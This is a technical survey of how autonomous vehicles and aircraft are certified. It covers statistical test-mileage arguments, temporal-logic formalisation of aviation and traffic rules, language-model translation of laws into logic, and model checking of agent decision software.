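# Formal verification and transparency in the assurance of autonomous systems

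## Autonomous systems, certification and the problem of evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and acts on its own decisions without human supervision, at least within set limits. Examples include driverless taxis, inspection drones, underwater survey vehicles and some household robots. Where such a system could hurt someone, its developer generally has to satisfy a regulator that it will behave acceptably, and the people who share a road or an airspace with it need some reason to believe the same. Formal verification and transparency are two relevant kinds of evidence. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case that the stated assumptions cover. Transparency is the honest transfer of relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

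### Level and scope of autonomy

Engineers in this field require more than independence to call a system autonomous. An assembly-line robot may run all day without human intervention, but the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that its designers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call this automation. They reserve "autonomy" for systems that pursue goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings, though they acknowledge that there is no universally agreed definition.

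In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define the level of autonomy as how far a system can operate without a human. They grade it on a scale adapted from the one that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for road vehicles. With partial autonomy, the operator watches constantly and must be ready to step in at once. With conditional autonomy, the operator can look away but must take over on request. A highly autonomous system needs no human attention in certain circumstances, such as within one district, and a fully autonomous system needs none in any circumstances.

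The scope of autonomy is the range of things the system can do by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that can schedule its cleaning around the household's habits has greater scope than one that can only cross a room and avoid the furniture. Designers often narrow a system's scope to reach a higher level of autonomy, because a machine with a narrow job is easier to leave unsupervised. For example, a robotaxi may serve only part of one city, and only in tolerable weather. Engineers call the conditions in which such a system is meant to work, including road type, weather and time of day, its operational design domain (ODD).

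### Regulations, standards and certification

Fisher and colleagues define a regulation as a rule, policy or law that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. A standard, in their terms, is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. They note that there are many standards that no regulator uses. They define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations, and point out that this is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. In American civil aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration makes the regulations, and developers of airborne software get approval mainly by meeting the objectives of DO-178C, a standard from a public-private partnership called RTCA.

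Verifying a system means determining whether it meets a set of requirements, while validating it means determining whether those requirements describe what people actually need. For example, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes driving software, recalled in the United States, that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software could have passed verification against the developers' own requirements, because the fault was in the requirement itself, which broke traffic law.

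### The missing licence

A certificate for a conventional aircraft or car covers only part of what keeps people safe. Much of the rest comes from a licensed human operator. Fisher and colleagues write that everyone assumes a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, "yet this is never spelled out in any system requirement".

Carmakers have long assumed that if a test driver can control a new car in a sample of situations, any other licensed driver can control it in those situations and in the many others that nobody tested. Wachenfeld and Winner describe this reasoning in *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, a 2015 study of how autonomous cars might be approved for production. A licence is evidence of much more than passing an exam, because a person old enough and fit enough to hold one has typically covered hundreds of thousands of kilometres as a road user and spent years learning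 how other people behave. Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no valid way to test a machine for what people learn this way.

Aviation relies on unwritten knowledge. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and can tell from an unfamiliar vibration that something is wrong. No rule requires the operator to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because a human would notice. Fisher and colleagues mention a real case in which an engine exploded and triggered a long series of seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software flying the aircraft would have needed someone to foresee the problem, or at least to give it a way to infer the cause from the alerts.

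The same gap exists for road vehicles. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen explain that a car can do this without moving dangerously, by stopping to avoid the risk of a crash and blocking a fire engine. In a worse case, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Few driving examiners would think to test whether a learner knows to find an injured person before moving the car.

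Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make all of these mistakes too, so the incidents show which situations the requirements failed to cover, not that robotaxis are worse. The ODD raises a similar difficulty. Traditional safety arguments cover operation within stated conditions and often leave it to the human to stay within them, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to recognise for itself that torrential rain has arrived despite a sunny forecast, and then respond in an acceptably safe way.

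The law, too, assigns duties to people such as pilots. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2025), a British consultation on the rules for autonomous flight, reviews where it does so and the problems that arise when software performs the function instead. It also covers who should bear civil and criminal responsibility.

When software replaces the licensed human, somebody has to specify that person's judgement and then show that the software reproduces it. Specifying it may be harder. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect human decision-makers to do what is "reasonable", but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing the machine's behaviour into reactions, rules and principles and treating each layer separately.

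### Hazards that nobody listed

Conventional certification often rests on three assumptions, which Fisher and colleagues set out explicitly:

1. The set of potential hazards and failures is finite.
2. Engineers can identify all of them beforehand.
3. The set will not change over the life of the system.

If these conditions hold, engineers can list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, reduce any risk that is too high, and release the product. The car industry roughly follows this process under ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

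The first two assumptions fit public roads poorly. Koopman and Widen suspect that road hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are very many and each is very rare. If so, a developer could remove every hazard seen so far and still face substantial risk from those not yet seen. Their example is a vision system whose training images contained too few people in yellow. It might not recognise a construction worker in a yellow jacket, or might not detect a person at all. An engineer would probably not have listed yellow clothing as a hazard in advance.

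Standards now partly address this. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, allows that specifications may be incomplete and has developers search for unknown dangerous scenarios, but it still assumes they will have found enough of them by release. UL 4600, which is for autonomous vehicles, allows for real uncertainty at release and requires developers to keep measuring safety in the field. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a study of automated driving, similarly argues that developers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world, so they have to monitor vehicles in service and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

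The third assumption fails because an autonomous system's surroundings change, sometimes through its own actions, and some systems change too. Winfield (2017), in *Part 1*, the first of a series of blog posts on robot safety, argued that this is why aircraft autopilots do not learn. Certification assumes that the system will stay as it was on the day of approval, but a system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so any certificate becomes invalid once the system has learned something. The objection applies most strongly to machines that keep learning in service. A neural network that its developers train beforehand and then freeze stays the same, at least until the next software update, which raises the same problem.

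Assurance is still possible despite these problems, but it is conditional. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that its makers must state plainly what it does and does not guarantee. Fisher and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, that regulators will keep imposing the old assumptions and so exclude autonomous systems from all but the most static environments.

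### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Because fatal accidents are rare, it is difficult to assess an autonomous car by counting crashes instead of listing hazards. Counting is appealing because, if the car has fewer crashes than human drivers do, it hardly matters whether anyone foresaw the causes. Wachenfeld and Winner worked out what the rarity of fatal accidents implies for this approach.

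Suppose human drivers average one fatal accident every $\bar{s}$ kilometres, and a test fleet of autonomous cars drives $a$ times that distance. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, the number of fatal accidents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, with mean $a$. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-a}$, which falls to 5% when $a$ is about 3. On German motorways, where $\bar{s}$ was 662 million km, that means about 2 billion km without a fatal accident.

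This is the shortest possible test, and most cars would fail it. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to be about 4.3 times as safe. A longer test is more forgiving because it leaves room for a few accidents. At about ten times the human interval, the fleet can have up to five fatal accidents and still show an improvement at the 5% level, and a car roughly twice as safe as human drivers has about an even chance of managing that. Ten times 662 million km is 6.62 billion km. (The exact multiple for five accidents is nearer 10.5, so the figure is slightly low.)

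The number is still cited, usually without its conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) presents it as the distance needed to demonstrate a reduction at 5% significance. The number also depends on the car being about twice as safe as human drivers and on the developer accepting a 50% chance of failing the test. For German roads of all kinds, which had one fatal accident per 210 million km in 2012, the same method gives 2.1 billion km. Safer roads need longer tests, even though motorways are among the easier places to drive. Strictly speaking, a change to the system would mean driving the whole distance again.

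Real fleets are still well short of these distances. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, reported 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. By September the total was 271 million, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is about 436 million km, or a fifteenth of the motorway figure. At the rate Waymo gave in June, 4 million miles a week, covering 6.62 billion km from scratch would take about twenty years.

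The mileage does provide useful evidence about injuries. Crashes that injure people are far more common than crashes that kill them, so a difference can be detected over far fewer miles. Over the 220 million miles, Waymo found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, or about 47 fewer crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

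This evidence is not available when a regulator has to decide about a new vehicle. Leahy and colleagues note that collecting enough real-world data for statistical results means running unverified systems for a long period. The record also reflects particular driving conditions. As Quartz (2026) reported, analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence about driving on a country lane.

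### Proofs and reasons

Simulation makes testing faster and safer, but the number of tests remains finite. Ghalan and colleagues contrast testing, which shows what the system does on chosen inputs, with formal verification, which starts from a mathematically described set of inputs and yields a guarantee for every input in the set, including those never tested.

Formal verification offers several ways to check whether a system has a required property. Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model or program, and if the property fails, it produces a step-by-step path to the failure. In theorem proving, a person constructs a logical proof and a computer checks it. In runtime verification, a monitor checks the property against the system's actual behaviour during operation, so it can catch a violation but cannot rule one out beforehand. Developers can combine the results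 with tests and operating data in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

A proof about a model applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model is accurate. A proof can also show compliance only with requirements that someone has written, so unforeseen hazards are a problem for proof as well as for testing.

Knowing what a system will do also does not always settle whether it is acceptable. Suppose two cars exceed the speed limit by the same amount on the same road. One car's software has the wrong value for the limit. The other's has the right value, but it speeds up because it has calculated that speeding briefly is the best or only way to avoid an accident. Fisher and colleagues use this example to argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did.

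Both cars would produce the same log of speed and position, but a certifier should expect different behaviour from them. The mistaken car will speed again wherever its information is wrong, whether or not there is an emergency, so its engineers need to repair a map or a sign reader. The other car is following a policy of speeding in emergencies, which somebody has to defend or remove. In Germany it would have had to be removed when Fisher and colleagues wrote, because German law forbade speeding even in life-threatening situations, on the ground that one should not endanger one person even to save another.

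Transparency supplies that sort of information to certifiers before release and to investigators after a crash. When non-experts can use it too, it counts as explainability. However, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of an international workshop, that researchers have not yet agreed on definitions of either term. The IEEE 7001 standard attempts to make transparency measurable by dividing it into levels.

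An early design choice partly determines how much of either kind of evidence a developer can offer. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a compromise between software that uses explicit symbols and rules, which is often easier to verify and understand, and machine learning, which usually handles large-scale problems better. A developer who chooses machine learning for that reason may find both proof and explanation harder to provide.

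## Turning rules written for people into properties a machine can check

Before anyone can prove that a system follows a rule, someone has to turn the rule into a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough for a computer to check. Fisher and colleagues count writing specifications among the biggest bottlenecks in formal verification, because rules for pilots and drivers are in ordinary prose and rely on the reader's judgement. An engineer has to resolve the ambiguities, restate the rule in terms of what the system can observe, write it as a formula, and check that the formula matches what the regulator meant.

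### The head-on rule

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues turned a few of the UK's Rules of the Air into properties a machine can check. Under one of these rules, "when two aircraft are approaching head-on, or approximately so", and there is a danger of collision, each "shall alter its course to the ...".

They wrote the rule in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. It treats a run of the system as a sequence of moments, and a statement such as "an object is approaching" is either true or false at each moment. The operator "always", written $\Box$, means that a statement is true now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written $\Diamond$, means that it is true now or at some later moment. The head-on rule became:

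$$\Box(\text{objectIsApproaching} \Rightarrow \text{direction} = \text{Right})$$

The property to check is that, at every moment, if an object is approaching, the aircraft's direction is to the right. The operator $\Box$, which means "at every moment", must apply to the whole implication. If it applied only to the second half, as in $\text{objectIsApproaching} \Rightarrow \Box(\text{direction} = \text{Right})$, an aircraft with an object approaching at the start of the run would have to keep turning right forever.

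The formula is much simpler than the rule. A single term, objectIsApproaching, covers both "head-on, or approximately so" and the danger of collision, and a simulated sensor unit determines when it is true. This was enough for Webster and colleagues, who wanted to check the aircraft's decisions and left specific heights and distances out of their model. The manufacturer of a real aircraft would have to settle more of these details.

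The rule does not say what angle counts as head-on. An engineer might require that the other aircraft be within $\theta$ degrees of the nose and that its heading be within $\theta$ degrees of directly opposite. If $\theta$ is too small, the software can satisfy the formula while ignoring an aircraft that any pilot would call head-on. If it is too large, the software will turn right in encounters that other rules govern. "Danger" needs a similar definition, perhaps that the two aircraft would pass within $d$ metres of each other if neither changed course. Both definitions depend on what the sensors report, so an aircraft that the sensors miss will not trigger the rule.

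Timing is harder than it looks. The formula above requires the right turn at the same moment as the approach. This works in a model where direction is just a variable, but a real aircraft takes time to bank. Using "eventually" instead, as in $\Box((\text{headOn} \land \text{danger}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{turningRight})$, sets no deadline at all, and an aircraft that turned right an hour later would comply. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe logics that put time limits on the operators, so that $\Diamond_{[0,T]}$ means "within $T$ time units". Even that would let the aircraft turn left first, provided that it turned right before the deadline. A third operator, "until", written $\mathcal{U}$, closes the gap:

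$$\Box\big((\text{headOn} \land \text{danger}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{turningLeft}\ \ \mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\ \ \text{turningRight})\big)$$

Whenever another aircraft is head-on and there is danger, the aircraft must start turning right within $T$ seconds and must not turn left before then. The rule doesn't give values for $\theta$, $d$ or $T$. Choosing each value is a safety decision that a regulator has to accept. The formula also binds only one aircraft, although the rule applies to both, because a developer cannot prove how the other aircraft's pilot will behave.

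Turning right is sometimes the wrong choice. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left, turning right would make a collision much more likely, and a sensible pilot would turn left. Webster and colleagues think that many rules have an unwritten exception for cases where following them is likely to cause a serious problem. They replaced their formula with three, under which the aircraft turns left if it believes that the other intends to go left, and turns right if it believes that the other intends to go right or cannot tell. This departs from the rule as written, but they argue that it matches what regulators expect of a human pilot. The new formulas still don't account for a hillside or a third aircraft on the right.

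Rules can also conflict. Near an aerodrome, UK rules required aircraft to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, so an aircraft meeting another head-on there would have to turn right under one rule and left under the other. Webster and colleagues gave the head-on rule priority by adding "and no object is approaching" to the aerodrome rule's conditions. They also used one term, toldOtherwise, for everything that could permit a right turn, including ground signals, the pattern of traffic and instructions from a controller.

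This work covered two rules, while the full regulations ran to about 15,000 words plus illustrations. Webster and colleagues formalised three rules in total. Sogokon and colleagues later reviewed the study and judged that formalising the whole document would not be feasible in practice.

### What regulators would have to supply

The three-layer framework of Fisher and colleagues separates the kind of decision the head-on rule requires from the kind its exceptions require. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as an autopilot holding a course. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer takes over when no rule fits the situation or when following one would be dangerous. In a pilot, the ability to handle such situations is called airmanship.

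Developers already have much of what they need for the reactions layer, because requirements for cruise control and lane following also apply to self-driving cars. They have to show that the car meets these requirements in a wide range of realistic conditions. The rules layer needs regulations that suit software. Current regulations assume human abilities and leave a lot to interpretation, so Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to write separate standards for software.

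The principles layer needs the most from regulators, who would have to decide which rules matter more than others, which outcomes are worse, and what counts as an acceptable reason to break a rule. For example, a failing drone might have to choose between crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary) into an unpopulated area and crashing in a populated one. Fisher and colleagues say it should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary. Software can make that choice reliably only if somebody has ranked the two outcomes.

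They also propose finding requirements by looking at how people get their licences. The developer asks what applicants are tested on, what examiners take for granted in any human, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what the designers of the controls assumed about the person using them.

Tests designed for people often have to change for software. A simulator can show whether software makes the fine adjustments needed to land a plane, but a written exam would show very little, because software can store an entire rulebook without being able to apply it. The developer should instead run scenarios that require the knowledge, or prove that the relevant properties always hold. Some requirements no longer apply. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude does not need landing skills, and software does not need to be checked for human traits such as egotism. Fisher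 and colleagues present the method as an outline that needs more work, particularly for unusual situations that are hard to anticipate.

### Proving too little

A system can satisfy a property in a way that defeats its purpose. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts, which it could do by grounding every aircraft. A proof that it satisfied the property would be correct even though the system was useless. To rule this out, the specification has to state how busy the system should be, for instance by requiring it to grant every take-off request within a set time, apart from listed exceptions.

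Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it can also happen within a single formula. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the head-on formula holds trivially in a model where no aircraft ever approaches. Engineers can guard against this by checking that an aircraft does approach in at least one run of the model.

Some prohibitions are so obvious to people that nobody writes them down. An aircraft that turned right and dived into the ground would still satisfy the head-on formula. Fisher and colleagues call these missing prohibitions "negative regulations". One example is that air traffic control must never instruct two planes to collide. They also mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987, in which patients received hundreds of times the normal dose. Such a machine must never irradiate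 a patient unless hospital staff have activated it.

### Structured English

Hazard analysis is one systematic way to look for missing requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. The analysts had asked what would happen if the robot failed to do something, did something it should not, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value, and they had also considered human error. This produced 146 requirements in ordinary English.

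Chakraborty and colleagues translated the rules with FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer fills in a sentence with fixed slots for the operating mode, triggering condition, component, timing and required response, and FRET generates the temporal logic formula. The developers of the dressing robot wanted it to take corrective action "in a timely manner", which became "Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied" in FRET. The 30 seconds came from an expert who had run dressing experiments in a laboratory. In another requirement, "timely" became five ticks of the system's clock, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

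The fixed wording makes it easier to overlook what a word means in the logic. "Upon" creates an obligation only when the condition becomes true. If the head-on rule used it, an aircraft could turn right briefly and then resume its collision course, because a continuing danger would not trigger the rule again. "Immediately" means at the same step of the model, which does not show that a physical robot reacts without delay. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) note in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* that if the engineer leaves the timing slot empty, FRET uses "eventually", which has no deadline.

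Translation changed the content of the requirements as well as their wording. Chakraborty and colleagues split some that contained several obligations and merged others that turned out to be the same, ending with 117. In an earlier project on an aircraft engine controller, by contrast, Farrell and colleagues expanded 14 requirements to 42 after talking to the manufacturer and studying its test cases. Merging can lose information. For example, two requirements for the dressing robot, one to listen for the user's speech and one to stop its own audio when the user speaks, ended up with identical formal text.

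FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy all the requirements together. For the dressing robot, it found that one requirement conflicted with two others. The robot had to confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk, but it also had to use more than one means of communication before confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues drafted a correction but did not report whether it removed every conflict. They also found that the requirements did not specify the robot's starting state in enough detail. Some checks ran out of time. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) had added probabilities to FRET's language, but the tool ignores them when it looks for conflicts.

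A set of requirements can pass this consistency check and still not be what anyone wanted. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore had a dressing expert and a FRET expert review every translated requirement. The project took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert.

### Traffic law and language models

Researchers have been formalising traffic law by hand for about a decade. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes temporal-logic versions of rules on following distance and overtaking, based on German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Some of these logics can also measure how close a car came to breaking a rule. Formalising traffic law raises difficulties similar to those with aviation rules. German law forbids a driver who moves left to overtake from endangering anyone behind,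 and Sogokon and colleagues describe how Rizaldi and others had to define "endangered" precisely before they could use the rule in a theorem prover.

Such rule books are also hard to keep up to date. Jian, Yu and colleagues point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) that laws differ between countries and even cities, change on particular dates, and often apply in combination. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues called it "a hopeless task" to run existing algorithms on existing standards and expect a clean formal specification. Large language models have since made automatic translation much more plausible, but the measured error rates are still high.

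In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived the rules from the solid white line on roads. With 19 worked examples to follow, the model got 12 right (60%). It got 15 right (75%) when it was prompted to identify who was doing what and then describe the scene before writing the code. With so few rules, this is weak evidence that the second method is better. In one incorrect translation, the model wrote "and" for "or" in describing a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. No method captured the reasoning that a driver must not start to overtake because the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

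A formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. *LTLGuard* (2026) used grammar constraints and retrieved examples to help Mistral-7B, a small open model, write formulas. The model produced valid syntax 92.8% of the time, but only 38.5% of its formulas had the right meaning.

Real laws are also much harder to translate than the usual test sentences. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) compared a standard benchmark, with entries averaging nine words, to sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273. Four language-model generators translated each entry into formulas. All the formulas for an entry had the same meaning in 86.7% of cases on the benchmark and 25% on the driving law.

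Saha and colleagues use such disagreements to improve the translation. Their system converts each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the sequences of events the formula allows. It then finds sequences that one formula accepts and another rejects, checks them against the legal text, and sends the results back to the language models for another attempt. Judging whether one sequence of events is legal is easier than judging a long formula, and a human reviewer could use the same technique. For 89 of 106 laws, the final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness. A formula can meet that condition and still be wrong, so the error rate was at least 16%.

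A system also has to identify when each law applies. Jian and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to match them to types of driving situation. It found nearly all the correct matches, but only about 19% of its proposed matches were correct. For example, it tended to link any mention of traffic lights with intersections, even where the law did not. Training it on a structured list of situations raised the figure to 76%.

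GPT-4.1 and these small models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current error rates may be considerably lower. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that these were becoming viable assistants for partly automated work. They had each model explain which phrase of the requirement each part of its formula came from, so that people without training in logic could check the formula.

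Better language models will not solve the problem of rules that leave out numbers. Zin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often translated "safe distance" into the term safe_distance without defining it. A stronger model could suggest a figure, but it would have no authority to decide what the law requires.

### Rules that depend on judgement

A more basic objection is that some rules cannot be formalised without changing them. Legislators deliberately use words such as "reasonable" and "due care" so that a rule can adapt to circumstances. Any fixed threshold will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Sogokon and colleagues add that some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and that nobody can currently formalise these requirements.

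One way to handle a vague rule is to choose an interpretation and defend it openly. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, did this for the duty to take reasonable care. Its responsibility-sensitive safety model starts from five rules, such as "right-of-way is given, not taken", and defines terms like safe distance mathematically. Critics objected that the model is designed to keep the car from being to blame for accidents rather than to avoid accidents altogether. An advantage of formalising the rule is that this flaw would be harder to find in a vague promise to drive carefully.

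Another reply is to write the exceptions into the rule, as researchers do with SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes each rule as a default followed, if necessary, by "hedge clauses" that apply when some condition overrides the default. For example, a care robot might remind its user aloud to take a medicine, but wait if visitors are present, unless the dose is urgent. The exception to the head-on rule has the same structure.

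Lawyers and ethicists can write these rules themselves in a language close to English. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps them find and fix faults in a set of rules. Researchers had already tried the tool's components in nine case studies. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start a step earlier, with the values behind the rules, and look for conflicts while a system is still being designed. Sometimes the conclusion is that nobody should build the system. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), a compliant agent is infeasible if developers cannot find a stable combination of abilities and rules.

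Hedge clauses cover only the exceptions that somebody thought of, and their conditions are still either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) addresses the true-or-false conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a distance could be safe to some degree. Someone still has to decide how the degree of safety depends on distance and what degree is enough.

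Nobody can fully specify the open world in advance, so Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that regulators approve particular uses in particular settings and revise both the approvals and the specification as evidence comes in, much as drug regulators first approve a medicine for limited use. In their example, a delivery drone that loses its wireless connection has to land wherever it is, and could come down on a delivery robot. Buildings block the signal more often in a city than in a suburb, so a regulator could allow suburban flights first. For the city, the designer could add a requirement that the drone land only on certain roofs.

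## Model checking the software that makes the decisions

Once a rule is written as a formula, engineers need a system to check it against. They cannot feasibly check a whole aircraft or car in every possible situation, so *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes exhaustively checking only the software that makes the high-level decisions.

Their approach requires a layered design. The bottom layer is the hardware, which engineers test in real conditions. Above it is the control software, such as an autopilot, which they analyse mathematically and test in simulators. At the top, a separate program decides where to go and what to do if something goes wrong. Once this program has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there by itself. The program steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

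An aircraft can have infinitely many positions and speeds, but the top-level program rarely uses exact numbers. It relies mostly on alerts that are either on or off, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes satellites in which a component called an abstraction engine converts a reading, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into a fact, such as "a thruster is broken".

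### Beliefs, goals and plans

The top-level program is a BDI agent, which chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These words are metaphors. A belief is an entry in the program's database, and it may be false. A desire is a goal that the programmer or another part of the system has given the agent. An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing, along with the steps it has selected.

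The agent works in a loop. It reads its sensors and messages and updates its beliefs. A new belief or goal can trigger a plan if the plan's guard, a list of conditions on the agent's beliefs and goals, is true. The agent then carries out the plan's steps, which may be commands to the control software, messages to other agents, or changes to its own beliefs and goals.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. Each Gwendolen plan has the form "event : guard <- deeds". In an aircraft, the event might be a request for a decision about an approaching object, the guard might be that the aircraft is in normal flight, and the deeds might include a turn to the right.

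### Running the agent through every case

AJPF, the tool that checks Gwendolen agents, extends Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA. Gwendolen programs run on Java, and AJPF replaces the usual Java runtime. It executes the agent's code and checks every state against the formula. Wherever the agent could receive different percepts (information from sensors), AJPF splits the run into branches and explores each one. Like other model checkers, it reports the path to any violation it finds.

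Most model checkers work on a separate mathematical description of a program, so somebody also has to show that the description matches the code. AJPF avoids this step by checking the agent's own code. Its formulas can refer to what the agent believes ($B$), has as a goal ($G$), intends ($I$) or does ($A$).

The head-on rule can serve as a small example. Suppose that an aircraft is flying straight near an aerodrome, where it has to make its ordinary turns to the left. The agent receives two yes-or-no percepts, one for whether another aircraft is approaching head-on and one for whether the navigation system wants a new heading. It has one plan for each of the four combinations:

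| Aircraft approaching? | New heading wanted? | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Turn left |
| Yes | No | Turn right, then record the approach |
| Yes | Yes | Turn right, then record the approach |

The property to check is that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it also believes that its direction is to the right:

$$\Box(B\,\text{objectIsApproaching} \Rightarrow B\,\text{direction(right)})$$

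The formula holds in all ten states for a single decision: one starting state, four after the percepts arrive, and five more as the plans carry out their steps.

Now suppose a programmer wants the last plan to deal with both alerts and adds "turn left" at the end. The other three plans still work, but in the fourth case the agent reaches an eleventh state, in which it believes that an aircraft is approaching and that its own direction is left. AJPF would report the path to that state: straight flight, both alerts, a right turn, a recorded approach and a left turn. An ordinary test would catch the mistake only if the tester happened to combine the two alerts.

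In their 2011 aircraft study, Webster and colleagues deliberately put essentially this error into the agent, which had 44 plans. AJPF found it when they checked the head-on rule.

The formula has a weakness, however. In the example, as in the plan that Webster and colleagues published, the agent records the approach only after turning right. If it recorded the approach first, the formula would be false until the turn. But with this order, an agent that ignored its collision sensor completely would never record an approach, so it would satisfy the formula vacuously. A better property would require a right turn within a few steps of the sensor's message.

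### The unmanned-aircraft studies

Webster and colleagues also built a simpler version of the 2011 agent and checked it with SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. SPIN took milliseconds to check a rule, whereas AJPF took minutes or hours. They still saw a use for AJPF because SPIN's language was poorly suited to more advanced decisions, such as those that depend on what another pilot intends.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014). Their agent controlled a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another, polling seven subsystems in turn, including fuel, navigation and air traffic control. Fifteen of the properties came from interviews with experts about what competent pilots do without a written rule, such as checking the fuel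 before taxiing. One property, which a human pilot would take for granted, was that the agent should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission was complete.

In this study, the formula for the head-on rule required only that the agent eventually switch to an emergency-avoidance phase if it believed there was an intruder aircraft. The formula did not cover turning right, because a separate route planner chose the turn. Compliance with the rule therefore depended on the planner, which AJPF did not check.

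AJPF also found a real mistake. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. AJPF found the fault after 28 states, in just under six minutes. The fault had not shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the programmers added the missing deletion, AJPF checked 365 states in almost two hours and found no error.

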